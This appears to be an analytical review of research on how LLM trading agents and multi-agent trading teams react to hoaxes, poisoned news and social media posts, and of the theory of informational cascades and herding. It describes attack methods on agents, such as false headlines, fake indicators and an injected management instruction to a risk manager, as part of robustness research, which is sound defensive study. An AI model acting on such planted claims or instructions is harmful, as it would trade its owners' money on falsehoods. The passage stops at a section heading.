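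GPT-5, a larger model that reasons before it answers, changed its decision in 45 percent of cases when tested on five selected attacks and five stocks. On the same attacks, the older GPT-4o changed its decision in 44 percent of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 65 percent. Wang and Saxena conclude that reasoning is no defence, but despite their similar averages, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on some attacks and worse on others. On the two false facts, which most resemble a hoax headline, GPT-5 changed its decision in 43 percent of cases and GPT-4o in 93 percent. On the fake indicator panel, GPT-5 changed its decision in 60 percent of cases and GPT-4o in none. With so few attacks and stocks, either difference could be partly due to which ones were selected.

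GPT-5 never acted on the false report of an arrest when the stock was Apple or Microsoft, the two in which it had no position. An agent that believed the report but had nothing to sell would naturally do nothing too, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5 doubted it. On the other three stocks, the false report changed between 33 and 100 percent of GPT-5's decisions.

### Selling shares the agent owns

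*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* fills the main gap in the benchmark, because every agent in its experiment owns shares. Wang and Saxena gave each model 300 shares in Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon Mobil, a limit of 600 shares, and recent prices. Half the cases included an unsourced headline that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The researchers tested every combination of nine recent price changes (from a 6 percent fall to a 6 percent rise), the presence or absence of the headline, two kinds of position (newly bought or showing a 3 percent loss) and the three stocks. Each model answered each of the 9 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 108 cases three times, which took 324 calls per model.

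When the headline was present, gpt-5.6-luna sold in 77 percent of cases, and deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash always sold. Nearly every order covered the whole position. Without the headline, Luna never traded, DeepSeek sold mainly when its position was losing money and the price had just fallen sharply, and Gemini often bought after a fall.

These results don't fit well with the earlier finding about credibility cues, because two of the three models sold every time even though the headline named no source. The selling rate is also much higher than in the benchmark, where the agent owned no shares and a false report of an SEC investigation changed only 29 percent of decisions. The models and prompts differ between the two studies, but owning shares probably explains much of the increase, since only an agent that owns shares needs to sell to avoid a loss.

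Both models usually sold even when the headline or prompt changed. Wang and Saxena tried a lowered profit forecast and a chief executive's resignation, as well as a longer prompt with summaries from analysts and a risk manager who urged caution. For each combination of headline and prompt, DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20.

The owner's description of the investor mattered more. When a sentence in the instructions described the investor as a buy-and-hold saver or a value investor, the model kept its shares. Across five descriptions of the investor, DeepSeek's selling rate fell from 100 to 67 percent and Luna's from 77 to 53 percent. Retail customers who write their own instructions might therefore get more varied reactions than the basic experiment suggests.

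### Four real hoaxes and one changed name

Wang and Saxena also gave the three models four of the false reports from the previous section, each attributed to its original source. The percentages show how often each model sold.

| False report | gpt-5.6-luna | deepseek-v4-flash | gemini-3.5-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, with another company's name | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, without Obama's name | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
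| Pentagon explosion | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on the Associated Press and Pentagon reports, and in 307 of those replies it wrote that the report needed confirmation. Yet it sold every time on the Emulex press release and usually on the unsourced SEC headline, though neither came with confirmation. Perhaps it treats reports of explosions, which journalists can quickly check, more cautiously than company news. It may also have recognised the two explosion reports as famous hoaxes without saying so.

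When the Associated Press tweet named Barack Obama, as it originally did, Gemini sold in only 28 percent of decisions. When "the President" replaced his name, it sold in 96 percent. Gemini didn't sell in 116 of its replies to the original, and in 98 of those it named the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Wang and Saxena conclude that Gemini appears to have remembered the event instead of judging the claim. Such memory doesn't help against a new hoax, so a test that reuses famous hoaxes would overstate how well an agent resists new ones.

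However, the test doesn't fully separate memory from judgement. Obama left office in January 2017, so even a model that had never read about the hack could use his name as a clue that the report is old or false, much like the 97-cent share price in the United Airlines article. Wang and Saxena count replies that mention the hack together with those that only call the report a hoax, so their figures can't show how often Gemini relied on memory. Naming the current president in the tweet would remove the clue about the date while keeping the rest of the wording.

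### Was selling a mistake?

A model that sells on a false report may have made a reasonable decision, since it can't know that the report is false. Wang and Saxena cite an average fall of 6.5 percent after news of a real SEC investigation. If an owner thinks such a report has only a 10 percent chance of being true, keeping the shares carries an expected loss of 0.65 percent. If the price hasn't moved yet and it costs 0.1 percent to sell and buy back, selling is the better choice even though the report is probably false. The calculation changes once others have sold, because the owner then sells at a lower price and misses the recovery.

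A single false report had little effect on the value of one account. In a simulation of two months' trading on six stocks, Wang and Saxena found that one false item raised the final value of a $10,000 account by an average of about $100 or less for good news and $125 for bad news. But the orders were large. The agent could borrow another $10,000, and each false item of good news led it to buy about $16,000 of stock.

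In both experiments, the model had to return an order immediately and couldn't look anything up. It could express doubt only by holding or trading less. Agents that customers connect to a broker can often search the web or call other tools, so they could look for a denial before selling. The experiments don't show how often they would.

### Fake news over a month of trading

Yan and colleagues tested an agent that chooses its own tools and another that always follows the same sequence of analysis, decision and order. Each started with $5,000 and traded about 100 US stocks for one simulated month at historical prices, without fees. The fake news consisted of invented crises and breakthroughs, timed to match real market dates. It replaced both the news and the social media posts about the chosen companies, so an agent that compared the two would have found that they agreed.

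The agent that chose its own tools earned 7.81 percent without news, more with genuine news (11.59 percent) and less with fake news (5.26 percent). The agent with the fixed procedure earned 5.83 percent with fake news, which Yan and colleagues describe as close to its normal result.

That comparison is unsound because they report no run of the fixed-procedure agent with genuine news. In their other experiments, it earned only 0.91 to 0.99 percent when nobody interfered with it, so taken literally, the results would mean that fake news made it about six times as profitable. Luck or some difference in the set-up is far more likely, and a single month with one return per condition can't rule out either.

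With fake news in the feed, the agent that chose its own tools held up to 77 percent of its portfolio in one stock. The agent with the fixed procedure never held more than 19 percent in one stock and kept most of its money in cash. A false story about one company could therefore affect only a small part of its portfolio, even if the agent treated the story as true.

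## How a false claim passes between agents that share messages

In a trading team of LLM agents, often only one or two members read news or social media, and the others work from their colleagues' reports. A false claim then has to pass through several messages before it leads to an order, and each agent that receives it might notice a problem.

### One false post in a trading team

*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a general team structure that fits several published designs. Analysts each study one type of information and write a report. A coordinator combines the reports into a forecast and a proposed trade. A risk controller checks the proposal against limits, such as those on position size and borrowing, and an executor sends the order.

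Suppose a false post claims that a fire has closed one of Apple's main suppliers. The social media analyst reads it along with nine other posts and reports that sentiment has turned negative because of a supply problem. The news analyst has found nothing about a fire, and the fundamentals analyst, which studies company accounts, reports strong profits. The coordinator may doubt the supply problem because neither of them mentions it, or it may conclude that the news reached social media first. If it proposes a sale, the risk controller will probably approve, since selling reduces the position and the risk limits don't depend on whether the fire happened. Only the social media analyst has seen the post, so no other agent can notice that it came from a week-old account.

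### How far the forecasts moved

Sua and colleagues built this team with GPT-4o-mini and replayed trading in Apple's shares from 1 November to 1 December 2021. An attacker added strongly negative posts about Apple every day, which only the social media analyst read. These posts made up between 15 and 75 percent of what it read. To see how far the false posts influenced each agent, the researchers compared its forecasts with those from a run without them:

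BSS = (1/TN) Σ (f_attack − f_clean)

BSS stands for belief signal shift. T is the number of decision times, N is the number of assets (here one), and f is the agent's numerical forecast for an asset at a given time. The sum covers all times and assets. If an agent's forecasts on two days were 0.5 and 0.3 without the false posts and −0.2 and −0.6 with them, the differences are −0.7 and −0.9, and the shift is their average, −0.8. A negative shift means the agent became more pessimistic.

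When 15 percent of posts were false, the social media analyst's forecasts shifted by −0.78 and the coordinator's by −0.41. At 75 percent, the shifts were −1.41 and −0.59. The other two analysts' forecasts therefore diluted the effect of the false posts, but by less than simple averaging would have. If the coordinator had averaged three forecasts on the same scale and only one had changed, its shifts would have been a third of the analyst's, or −0.26 and −0.47.

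Sua and colleagues then tried other designs with the same negative posts. The table gives the shift in the final forecast and the change in the month's return, in percentage points.

| Design | Shift, 15% false | Shift, 75% false | Return, 15% false | Return, 75% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent that reads everything | −1.15 | −1.39 | −5.2 | −5.4 |
| Three analysts, one coordinator | −0.41 | −0.59 | −0.6 | −4.4 |
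| Two coordinators that exchange views | −0.28 | −0.48 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| One optimistic and one pessimistic coordinator | −0.40 | −0.59 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| Three coordinators with overlapping tasks | −0.31 | −0.40 | +0.1 | −0.8 |

The single agent did worst, and every team with more than one coordinator lost little. However, the size of the shift in the forecast is a poor predictor of the loss. The pair of optimistic and pessimistic coordinators had almost exactly the same shifts as the single coordinator, but at 75 percent the pair lost 1.3 points, while the single coordinator lost 4.4. A shift costs money only if it changes the position, which depends on where the forecast started.

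The change in returns also depends on the month. Apple's shares rose by about 10 percent in November 2021, so an agent that became pessimistic missed part of that gain. In a falling market, the same posts could have saved it money. Sua and colleagues acknowledge that a negative campaign may sometimes match the fundamentals and have different effects.

Sua and colleagues also report the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its volatility, scaled to a year. For the team with one coordinator, it rose by 0.9 with 15 percent false posts but fell by 5.5 with 30 percent. They put the turning point at around 30 to 45 percent. However, a month has only about 21 trading days, and the ratio is very unstable over so short a period. In the team with optimistic and pessimistic coordinators, 45 percent false posts lowered the return by 0.1 points but raised the Sharpe ratio by 5.5. The turning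 point may therefore be partly noise, although the loss of return also grew sharply, from 0.6 points with 15 percent false posts to 3.2 points with 30 percent.

The tests gave mostly similar results with a second small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Teams with several coordinators again lost little, but the team with one coordinator lost 6.1 points at 75 percent, more than the single agent's 4.7, so dividing the work doesn't always help. A coordinator also doesn't always dilute what it receives. When the attacker posted a random mix of positive and negative claims, GPT-4o-mini's coordinator shifted further than the social media analyst at every level.

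One stock in one month is a narrow basis for ranking designs. The attack also differs from a hoax because it was a month of hostile posts that the researchers assumed would reach the analyst. For a company as widely discussed as Apple, supplying even 15 percent of an analyst's reading could take a lot of effort unless many accounts copied the same false story.

### Chain, aggregator and debate

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena tested three team layouts with something closer to a hoax. In the chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, which reports to a trader. In the aggregator layout, three analysts (of fundamentals, price patterns and sentiment) report to an aggregator, which summarises their views for the trader. In the debate, three analysts form their own views and exchange them over two rounds, then the trader reads the whole discussion.

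Each layout received one false item of each type from the main benchmark, on eight stocks, with five repetitions. That makes 200 runs per layout. The table shows how often the false item changed the team's action.

| False information | Single agent | Chain | Aggregator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single false fact | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Invented technical indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
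| The same claim from several apparent sources | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| One-sided selection of evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| Vague claim about sentiment | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| **All types** | **75%** | **28%** | **9%** | **74%** |
| **All types, against the layout's own normal decision** | **75%** | **31%** | **10%** | **84%** |

Most of the figures compare a team's action with what the single agent would have done without the false item. A team that rarely trades could look resistant on that measure, so Wang and Saxena also compared each team with its own normal decision. The results for the chain and the aggregator changed little, but the debate did worse than the single agent by this second measure.

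The first row matters most for hoaxes, and it shows a very large difference between layouts. But each layout had 40 runs, so the aggregator's 12 percent is about five runs, which could all come from one stock.

Wang and Saxena think the aggregator and the risk evaluator help by checking the false claim against the other analysts' views and the real price indicators. That can't be the whole explanation, because the three analysts in the aggregator layout read the same news feed and had no separate source about the claim. The trader may simply have received a cautious summary instead of an alarming headline, and such a summary would also weaken true news. With the ordinary news feed, the aggregator team made the same decision as the single agent on all eight stocks, but only one of those decisions was a trade, so the comparison can't show whether the team would still sell after a real arrest.

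### How one source becomes three opinions

In a debate, three analysts each read the false headline and form a negative view because of it. When they exchange views, each finds that the other two agree, and may become more confident. The trader then reads a discussion in which all three recommend selling, and nothing in it makes clear that they rely on the same headline.

A trader that counts opinions without tracing their sources will be far too confident when those opinions share a source. Suppose a trader starts out undecided, and one analyst's warning makes it 70 percent likely that the shares will fall. Three independent warnings of the same quality would raise the odds of a fall from 7:3 to 343:27, or about 93 percent. If all three come from one headline, the second and third add no information, and the probability should stay at 70 percent.

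The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. The debate also differs from the other layouts because its trader reads the full discussion instead of a report. Perhaps the debate would work better if a separate agent summarised it. Wang and Saxena also tested adding a false statement that analysts had already agreed to sell. On six stocks, this raised the attack's success rate from 83 to 100 percent for a single agent and from 97 to 100 percent for the debate. The false statement persuaded the single agent, but the debate team was already misled so often that its rate could hardly rise.

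In all three layouts, the false claim appeared in at least one intermediate message in every run, even when the trader did nothing. Wang and Saxena searched the messages for the claim's most distinctive words, so a message such as "reports of an arrest remain unconfirmed" would also count. An agent can hardly express doubt about a claim without repeating it. The trader's restraint in the chain and aggregator layouts therefore came from how the messages presented the claim, or from the other evidence beside it. If the team stores its messages, the claim also remains available for later decisions, and a later summary might leave out the doubt.

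### Does any layout protect reliably?

In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude that no layout for a team of trading agents is inherently robust. They tested four layouts on Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and bitcoin over the 61 trading days of the first quarter of 2026. Each team had a market analyst, a social media analyst and a news analyst. In the first layout, the three analysts took a majority vote. In the second, a single decision agent combined their reports. In the third, the agents passed information along a chain. In the fourth, each analyst read the others' reports and revised its own before an averaging step.

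The researchers replaced 10 percent of the news articles with invented ones that favoured buying or selling. Their success rate is the share of days on which the team of agents changed its decision to the one the attacker wanted, excluding days when it would have made that decision anyway. A change from buying to holding wouldn't count if the attacker wanted a sale, so the figures aren't comparable with Wang and Saxena's.

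| Model and attacker's aim | Majority vote | Peer revision | Chain | One decision agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, sell | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1, buy | 44.2% | 14.2% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, sell | 4.1% | 29.0% | 23.2% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, buy | 43.4% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 66.7% |

No method was best in every test. With GPT-4.1, majority voting almost completely blocked false bad news but gave the worst result for false good news. A decision to buy or sell needs two of three votes, so one misled analyst can't force a trade. But on 44.6 percent of the days in the false good news test, at least one of the other analysts already wanted to buy, and the misled analyst supplied the second vote. When the attacker influenced two of the three analysts, the attack's success rate rose to 68.7 percent.

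Peer revision is the layout most like a debate, and the two studies disagree on whether such discussion helps. In Na and colleagues' study, it was the best protection against false good news with GPT-4.1 but the worst against both kinds of false news with Qwen. They suggest that the Qwen analysts may have spread the corrupted report while revising their own. Wang and Saxena's debate, which used GPT-4o-mini, gave no protection. Whether discussion helps therefore seems to depend on the model and on the steps that follow it.

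Na and colleagues also tried to predict a layout's weakness from its structure alone, with the score

APS = (1 − p) / (1 + k)

A higher adversarial signal preservation score (APS) predicts a weaker layout. In the formula, k is the number of stages at which agents combine or revise reports before the final decision, and p is 1 if the team votes and 0 if it doesn't. The formula assumes that every extra stage dilutes a false report and that a vote always removes it. The score correlates strongly with the four layouts' average attack success rates (0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.88 for Qwen), but four averages are very few, and the researchers devised the score after seeing the results. Across the 240 combinations of model, attack, asset and layout, the correlation was only 0.18.

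Both studies nevertheless found that most teams did better than a single agent. In Na and colleagues' tests, attacks meant to trigger buying succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 70 percent of cases when it worked alone and in 29 to 48 percent when it was part of a team, depending on the team's layout. For Qwen, the figures were 88 percent alone and 60 to 82 percent in a team. These averages include hidden commands and tampering with an analyst's instructions as well as false news.

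The agent that makes the final decision remains a weak point in any layout. In a separate test on a fuller team, Na and colleagues placed a fake instruction from management in the input of the risk manager, which made the final decision. The team then followed the attacker in more than 95 percent of cases, whatever the other agents had concluded. This attack requires access to the system, so an outsider with only a false headline couldn't carry it out.

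A layout's effect on correlated trading depends on how many owners use it. If every owner used the same aggregator layout, most false headlines might cause no trades, but one that misled one team could mislead all of them at once. The experiments tested one team at a time, so they don't show how often that would happen.

### Claims that pass between different owners' agents

Agents with different owners can exchange claims without a direct connection. One agent publishes a market comment that repeats a false report, and another owner's agent later finds the comment in a search and treats it as evidence. False claims can also spread through a shared memory or database that several agents read and write. An agent that summarises its owner's inbox may forward a false claim to a colleague, whose own agent then receives it from someone the colleague trusts.

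These routes are slower than a common news feed, because an agent has to read, write and send something before the next one can act. But they can reach agents that never saw the original report, and they can keep the claim in circulation after its author has deleted it.

Something similar has already happened outside finance. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 investigation into paid services that filled the web with articles about a smart wristband that didn't exist. Several AI assistants later recommended the wristband as a top choice.

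Yu and colleagues studied the process in a simulation with 540 invented claims and ten models. Some agents, the fabricators, had instructions to promote a false claim. The others only had to assess it. In every round, each agent searched a simulated web, read messages from its neighbours, and accepted the claim, rejected it or remained uncertain. It then updated its private memory. An agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which others could find in the next round.

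In the worst case, ordinary agents accepted the claim in 96 percent of their final answers. When the researchers removed the fabricators but left their articles and the agents' memories in place, acceptance barely fell. Acceptance also stayed high in a version where ordinary agents published nothing. Republishing can therefore keep a claim circulating, but here the fabricators' messages and articles were enough to persuade most agents without it.

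Yu and colleagues report that corrections reduced acceptance of false claims from 84.4 to 27.8 percent, and that refuting the specific claim worked better than giving a general warning. If trading agents behaved this way, some would still hold a false report in memory after the company had denied it, and might act on it when they next reviewed the stock. But the agents in the study risked no money when they accepted a claim, and the fabricators kept promoting it round after round, whereas a typical market hoax is a single report that someone soon denies.

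*Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (2024) described false knowledge that spread among ordinary agents and kept influencing them after their conversation ended.

Agents can pass on commands as well as claims. Sua and colleagues cite the 2024 study *Agent Smith*, in which a single malicious input took over many agents at an exponential rate.

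## How traders copy one another by watching trades

An agent can also imitate other traders by watching their trades, without reading anything they write. *A simple model of herd behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and a paper by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch from the same year show how people who reason correctly can still make the same mistake by copying one another's actions.

### Why the third person ignores their own signal

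Suppose people decide one after another whether to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. The share is equally likely to be good (worth more than the price) or bad (worth less). Each person has a private signal, such as their own research, which is right 70 percent of the time. They can see what earlier people did, but not those people's signals.

The first person has only their own signal, so they follow it. If they buy, everyone can tell that the signal was good. A second person with a good signal also buys. If the second signal is bad, the two cancel out, and the second person flips a coin.

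Now suppose the third person sees two purchases. The first purchase certainly reflects a good signal. The second is weaker evidence, because it may be the result of a coin flip. A second person buys with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85 if the share is good and 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65 if it is bad. The odds that the share is good are therefore

(0.7/0.3) × (0.85/0.65) ≈ 3.05

or about 75 percent. If the third person's own signal is bad, the odds fall to 1.31, or 57 percent, which is still a reason to buy. The third person therefore buys whatever their signal. The fourth knows this, learns nothing from the third purchase, and is in exactly the same position. So is everyone who follows, and an informational cascade has begun.

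Cascades are often wrong. If the share is bad, the first two people both buy with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195 and both sell with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. Otherwise their actions cancel out and the process starts again with the next person. About 25 percent of cascades therefore end on the wrong action (0.195/(0.195 + 0.595)), only slightly better than the 30 percent error rate of someone who relies on their own signal alone. If 100 people pooled their signals, the majority would almost never be wrong, but in a cascade most of those signals never influence anyone's action.

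A cascade is also fragile. A thousand purchases in a cascade carry no more information than the first two, so the odds stay at about 3 to 1. A single contrary public report, as reliable as one private signal, is enough to make people follow their own signals again. A company's denial of a hoax is normally much more reliable than that, so it should end a cascade as soon as traders see it.

### What falsified signals change

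Suppose the share is good, but a hoaxer has falsified the first person's signal, so that person sells. The second person then sells with probability 0.65, which starts a selling cascade. If the second person buys instead, the process starts over, with the usual 25 percent risk of a wrong cascade. One falsified signal therefore raises the chance of a wrong cascade from 25 to 74 percent. In this model, falsifying the first two signals makes a wrong cascade certain, however many people with honest signals come later.

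This calculation assumes that nobody suspects a hoax. *Observational Learning with Fake Agents* (Poojary and Berry, 2020) models what happens when people do. Some participants are fakes who always appear to buy, and everyone knows how common they are. Honest participants therefore give each purchase less weight, but they give each refusal full weight because only honest participants refuse.

For a bad product and signals that are 70 percent accurate, their formulas give a 14 percent chance of a buying cascade when fakes are very rare. The chance rises to 37 percent as the share of fakes approaches 31 percent. Just above that level it drops to 21 percent, because people now need to see at least three purchases in a row, instead of two, before they ignore a signal that the product is bad. Adding fakes can therefore backfire, but this depends on people knowing roughly how common fakes are, and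 traders who see a sudden wave of selling don't know that.

### A price that moves with each trade

In *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Avery and Zemsky (1998) raised the main objection to applying this model to financial markets. The model assumes a fixed price, which suits decisions such as whether to buy newly issued shares at a set price. But on an exchange, each trade moves the price, which removes the reason to copy.

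Suppose the share will be worth either 100 or 0, and a market maker always sets the price at the share's expected value given the trades so far. The price starts at 50, rises to 70 after one purchase and reaches 84.5 after a second. A third trader with a bad signal thinks the share is worth 70, because the bad signal cancels one of the two good ones. This trader would buy at a fixed price of 50 but does better to sell at 84.5.

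The same holds after any series of trades. If q is the probability of the high value that the price implies, then

100 × 0.7q / (0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)) > 100q > 100 × 0.3q / (0.3q + 0.7(1 − q))

for every q between 0 and 1. The left side is the share's value to a trader with a good signal, the middle is the price, and the right side is its value to a trader with a bad signal. Everyone therefore does best by following their own signal, and each trade adds new information to the price.

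Falsified signals still distort the price in this version, but only temporarily. If the share is worth 100 and the first two signals are falsely bad, the price falls to 15.5. A third trader with a genuine good signal values the share at 30 and buys. Since most later signals are right, the price gradually recovers.

According to Romano's review *Informational Cascades in Financial Economics*, cascades are rare when prices adjust continuously and traders can choose how much to invest. The size of an order then shows how confident the trader is. The models in Wang and Saxena's experiment nearly always sold their whole position, so LLM agents' orders may reveal less about their confidence than people's orders do.

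### Uncertainty that brings herding back

Avery and Zemsky found that herding returns when the market is unsure whether there is any news at all, as well as whether the news is good or bad. Suppose the market maker thinks there is only a 15 percent chance that something has happened to the company. If nothing has happened, people trade at random. The market maker therefore treats two purchases as mostly random and raises the price only from 50 to 57.9.

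A trader with a signal knows that something has happened and that 95 percent of the earlier trades came from people who also had signals, so the trader takes the two purchases as strong evidence of good news. Even with a bad signal, the trader values the share at 68.6, above the price, and buys. Copying is now profitable because the price has moved too little.

This kind of herding doesn't necessarily distort prices, because the market maker knows that traders who herd reveal little and gives their trades less weight. Avery and Zemsky therefore add uncertainty about how good the traders' information is. If the market maker can't tell well-informed traders from badly informed ones who are copying each other, it can mistake a run of trades for solid evidence. Romano concludes that several kinds of uncertainty together can lead to significant short-run mispricing. A hoax may create such conditions,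 because the sellers appear to know something and the market maker can't tell how reliable their source is.

### Do language models herd?

Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve System (the US central bank), tested language models in a market of this kind. Their July 2025 draft, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), repeats an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009. The original participants were 32 people who worked for financial institutions in London.

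Eight participants trade with a computerised market maker for eight rounds. The asset is worth 0 or 100, and signals about its value are 70 percent accurate. In every round, all participants say what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. A computer selects one of them, draws a signal and carries out the matching decision. Everyone sees the trade and the new price but not the signal, and each participant trades once. Because participants answer for both signals, researchers can see whether the signal changes their decisions.

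Hansen and Lee call a decision rational if the participant would buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one. They call it a cascade decision if the participant would make the same trade on either signal. A cascade decision is herding if it follows the majority of earlier trades and contrarian if it goes against them.

They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. According to their summary, the models made rational decisions 56 to 92 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. Cascades made up 0 to 5 percent of the models' decisions and about 20 percent of the professionals'. All the models' cascades were contrarian. The draft was preliminary, and its results table gives somewhat different averages for rational decisions, 61 and 95 percent.

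In slides from June 2026 and a revised draft, Hansen and Lee (2026) added a fourth model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reasons before it answers. The table shows their new averages. In the version with a certain event, everyone knows that the asset's value has changed, so traders always do best by following their own signals. The version with an uncertain event uses the 15 and 95 percent figures from the example above.

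| Decision | People, certain event | Models, certain event | People, uncertain event | Models, uncertain event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows both signals (rational) | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follows one signal and doesn't trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Same trade on both signals (cascade) | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| No trade on either signal | 12% | Under 1% | 17% | 0% |
| Trades against both signals | 3% | 0% | Under 1% | 0% |

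The gap in herding between people and models is smaller than the gap in cascades, because people's cascades were often contrarian too. The models never herded, and Hansen and Lee estimate that the professionals herded in about 5 percent of decisions when the event was certain and 6 percent when it was uncertain.

### Why the models didn't follow the crowd

The models' explanations suggest that they mostly ignored what other traders had done. In one case with an uncertain event, four of the six earlier traders had bought and one had sold, and the price was 61.77. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that the asset was worth 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it would buy on the first and sell on the second. These values are based on the signal alone. Including the earlier trades raises them to 96 and 83, so buying is better in both cases.

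The same mistake explains the contrarian trades. Whatever its signal, an agent that always values the asset at 70 or 30 will sell once the price is above 70 and buy once it is below 30. At a price of 15.52, one Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent bought despite a bad signal because it thought the asset was worth 30. The earlier trades had justifiably lowered the price, and the correct value was about 7.

It also changes how the 97 percent should be interpreted. When the event is uncertain, the price stays close to 50, so an agent that ignores other people's trades will always buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one, and each of those decisions counts as rational. But herding would have been more profitable in 37 percent of the models' decisions. The professionals also missed most of these opportunities, taking them in only about 4 percent of all decisions.

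Hansen and Lee acknowledge that a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its decision. Llama 3 is also an exception. It rarely calculated a value from the signal alone and mentioned the market trend or earlier trades more often than the other models, yet it still followed its signals almost every time.

Hansen and Lee then told the models in each round whether following the herd was optimal. When the event was uncertain, the models herded in 47 percent of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 herded in 75 percent of decisions, while Nova Pro never did. The models' reluctance to herd can therefore change, and an owner who wants higher profits might well write instructions that remove it. In a real market, however, nobody can tell the agent when herding is optimal.

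Agents that herd only when it is optimal can still cause large errors. Hansen and Lee simulated 1,000 markets in which traders behaved like these guided models. After 100 trades, the price was within 0.13 of the true value in at least three quarters of the markets, but in the worst case it was wrong by almost 100. A few cascades started from wrong signals, much as in the simple model.

Unexpectedly, when the prompt described the trader as a typical human driven partly by greed and fear, the models made rational decisions 90 percent of the time with a certain event, compared with 61 percent without a description. Hansen and Lee nevertheless consider the results similar across descriptions. In Wang and Saxena's experiment, descriptions of the investor clearly changed how often models sold, so such descriptions may still matter.

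The percentages are also less precise than they look. Each model's hundreds of decisions came from only four sessions, and all agents in a session saw the same prices and trades. When Hansen and Lee ran ten sessions with an uncertain event, the share of rational decisions fell from 97 to 89 percent, and about 4 percent of decisions were contrarian. All four models are now several generations old.

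### Private signals and public headlines

The experiment tests whether an agent abandons its private information to follow others, not what happens when everyone receives the same false report. Signals in the experiment are independent, so if all the agents follow their own, some buy while others sell. If the only signal is a false headline that every agent sees, following it makes them all sell, which is known as shared-input correlation. An agent that never herds can therefore still take part in a crash.

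Hansen and Lee expect agents that rely on private information to react less alike, but they add that traders may also use AI to interpret news, which could make their signals more similar. They also found a misreading that a whole group of agents could share. When a red signal meant good news and a green one bad news, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way in every decision, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected.

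Some agents may not have seen the headline and notice only that others are selling. If they behave like the models in the experiment, they won't join in, and some may buy once the price has fallen far enough. That would soften a crash, but stop-loss orders and trend-following programs would still sell.

Studies of simulated markets have not settled whether LLM traders stabilise prices. Hansen and Lee cite work by Henning and colleagues in which LLM traders kept prices close to the fundamental value. *Machine Spirits* (2026), however, concludes that it is hard to predict whether a market with LLM agents will produce a bubble, and that agents trying to maximise their earnings may make prices more volatile. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that LLM traders show many human biases but act on their stated expectations more consistently than people do. If so, an LLM trader that held a false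 belief would be more likely than a person to trade on it.

### Rumours in a simulated social network

Real investors watch one another's trades and also discuss their reasons for trading. *TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a stock market with an online forum. Its 100 agents all ran on GPT-4o and traded ten share indexes, built from 50 large Shanghai stocks, over five months of 2023. Their orders set the prices.

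The researchers based the agents' personalities on 639 real users of Xueqiu, a Chinese investment forum. One agent, for example, quickly sold shares that had gained more than 10 percent but held on to losing ones. Each day the agents read and voted on posts, searched for news, updated their beliefs about the market, decided whether to trade, and shared their views.

The forum showed agents posts from others who traded in a similar way. Yang and colleagues measured the similarity of two agents as

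S = Σ min(w₁, w₂) / Σ max(w₁, w₂)

w₁ and w₂ are the two agents' scores for how much they have traded in an industry, with recent trades counting for more, and the sums cover all industries. If one agent scores 4 in banking and 1 in energy, and another scores 2 and 1, their similarity is (2 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. A rumour about banks that starts with one bank investor would therefore tend to reach other bank investors first, who are also the most likely to have bank shares to sell.

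Yang and colleagues tested the effect of rumours by replacing some of the news with negative, more sensational claims and sending them to the best-connected agents. The agents' valuations were 27.5 percent lower than in a run with ordinary news, and prices fell sharply. The ratio of selling to buying rose from 0.495 to 0.997. The researchers describe this as panic-driven selling, but at that ratio the agents were selling only about as much as they were buying.

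It is unclear how much of the fall came from agents influencing one another, because the forum was active in both runs. A run with the same rumours but no forum would separate the effect of discussing the rumours from the effect of reading them. The rumours also replaced genuine news, so the agents had less true information to weigh against them. Because Yang and colleagues designed the agents to imitate human investors, including their biases, the result may be better evidence of how people react to rumours than of how agents would react if their owners wanted them to make money.

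TwinMarket doesn't necessarily contradict Hansen and Lee's finding that models ignore the crowd. Hansen and Lee's agents saw only that others had bought or sold, whereas TwinMarket's agents could read other investors' opinions and reasons. A language model may well give more weight to a written argument than to a list of trades. If so, an agent that sells on a false report and then posts its reasons could spread the error much further than one that sells without comment.

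## Why separately run agents make the same mistake

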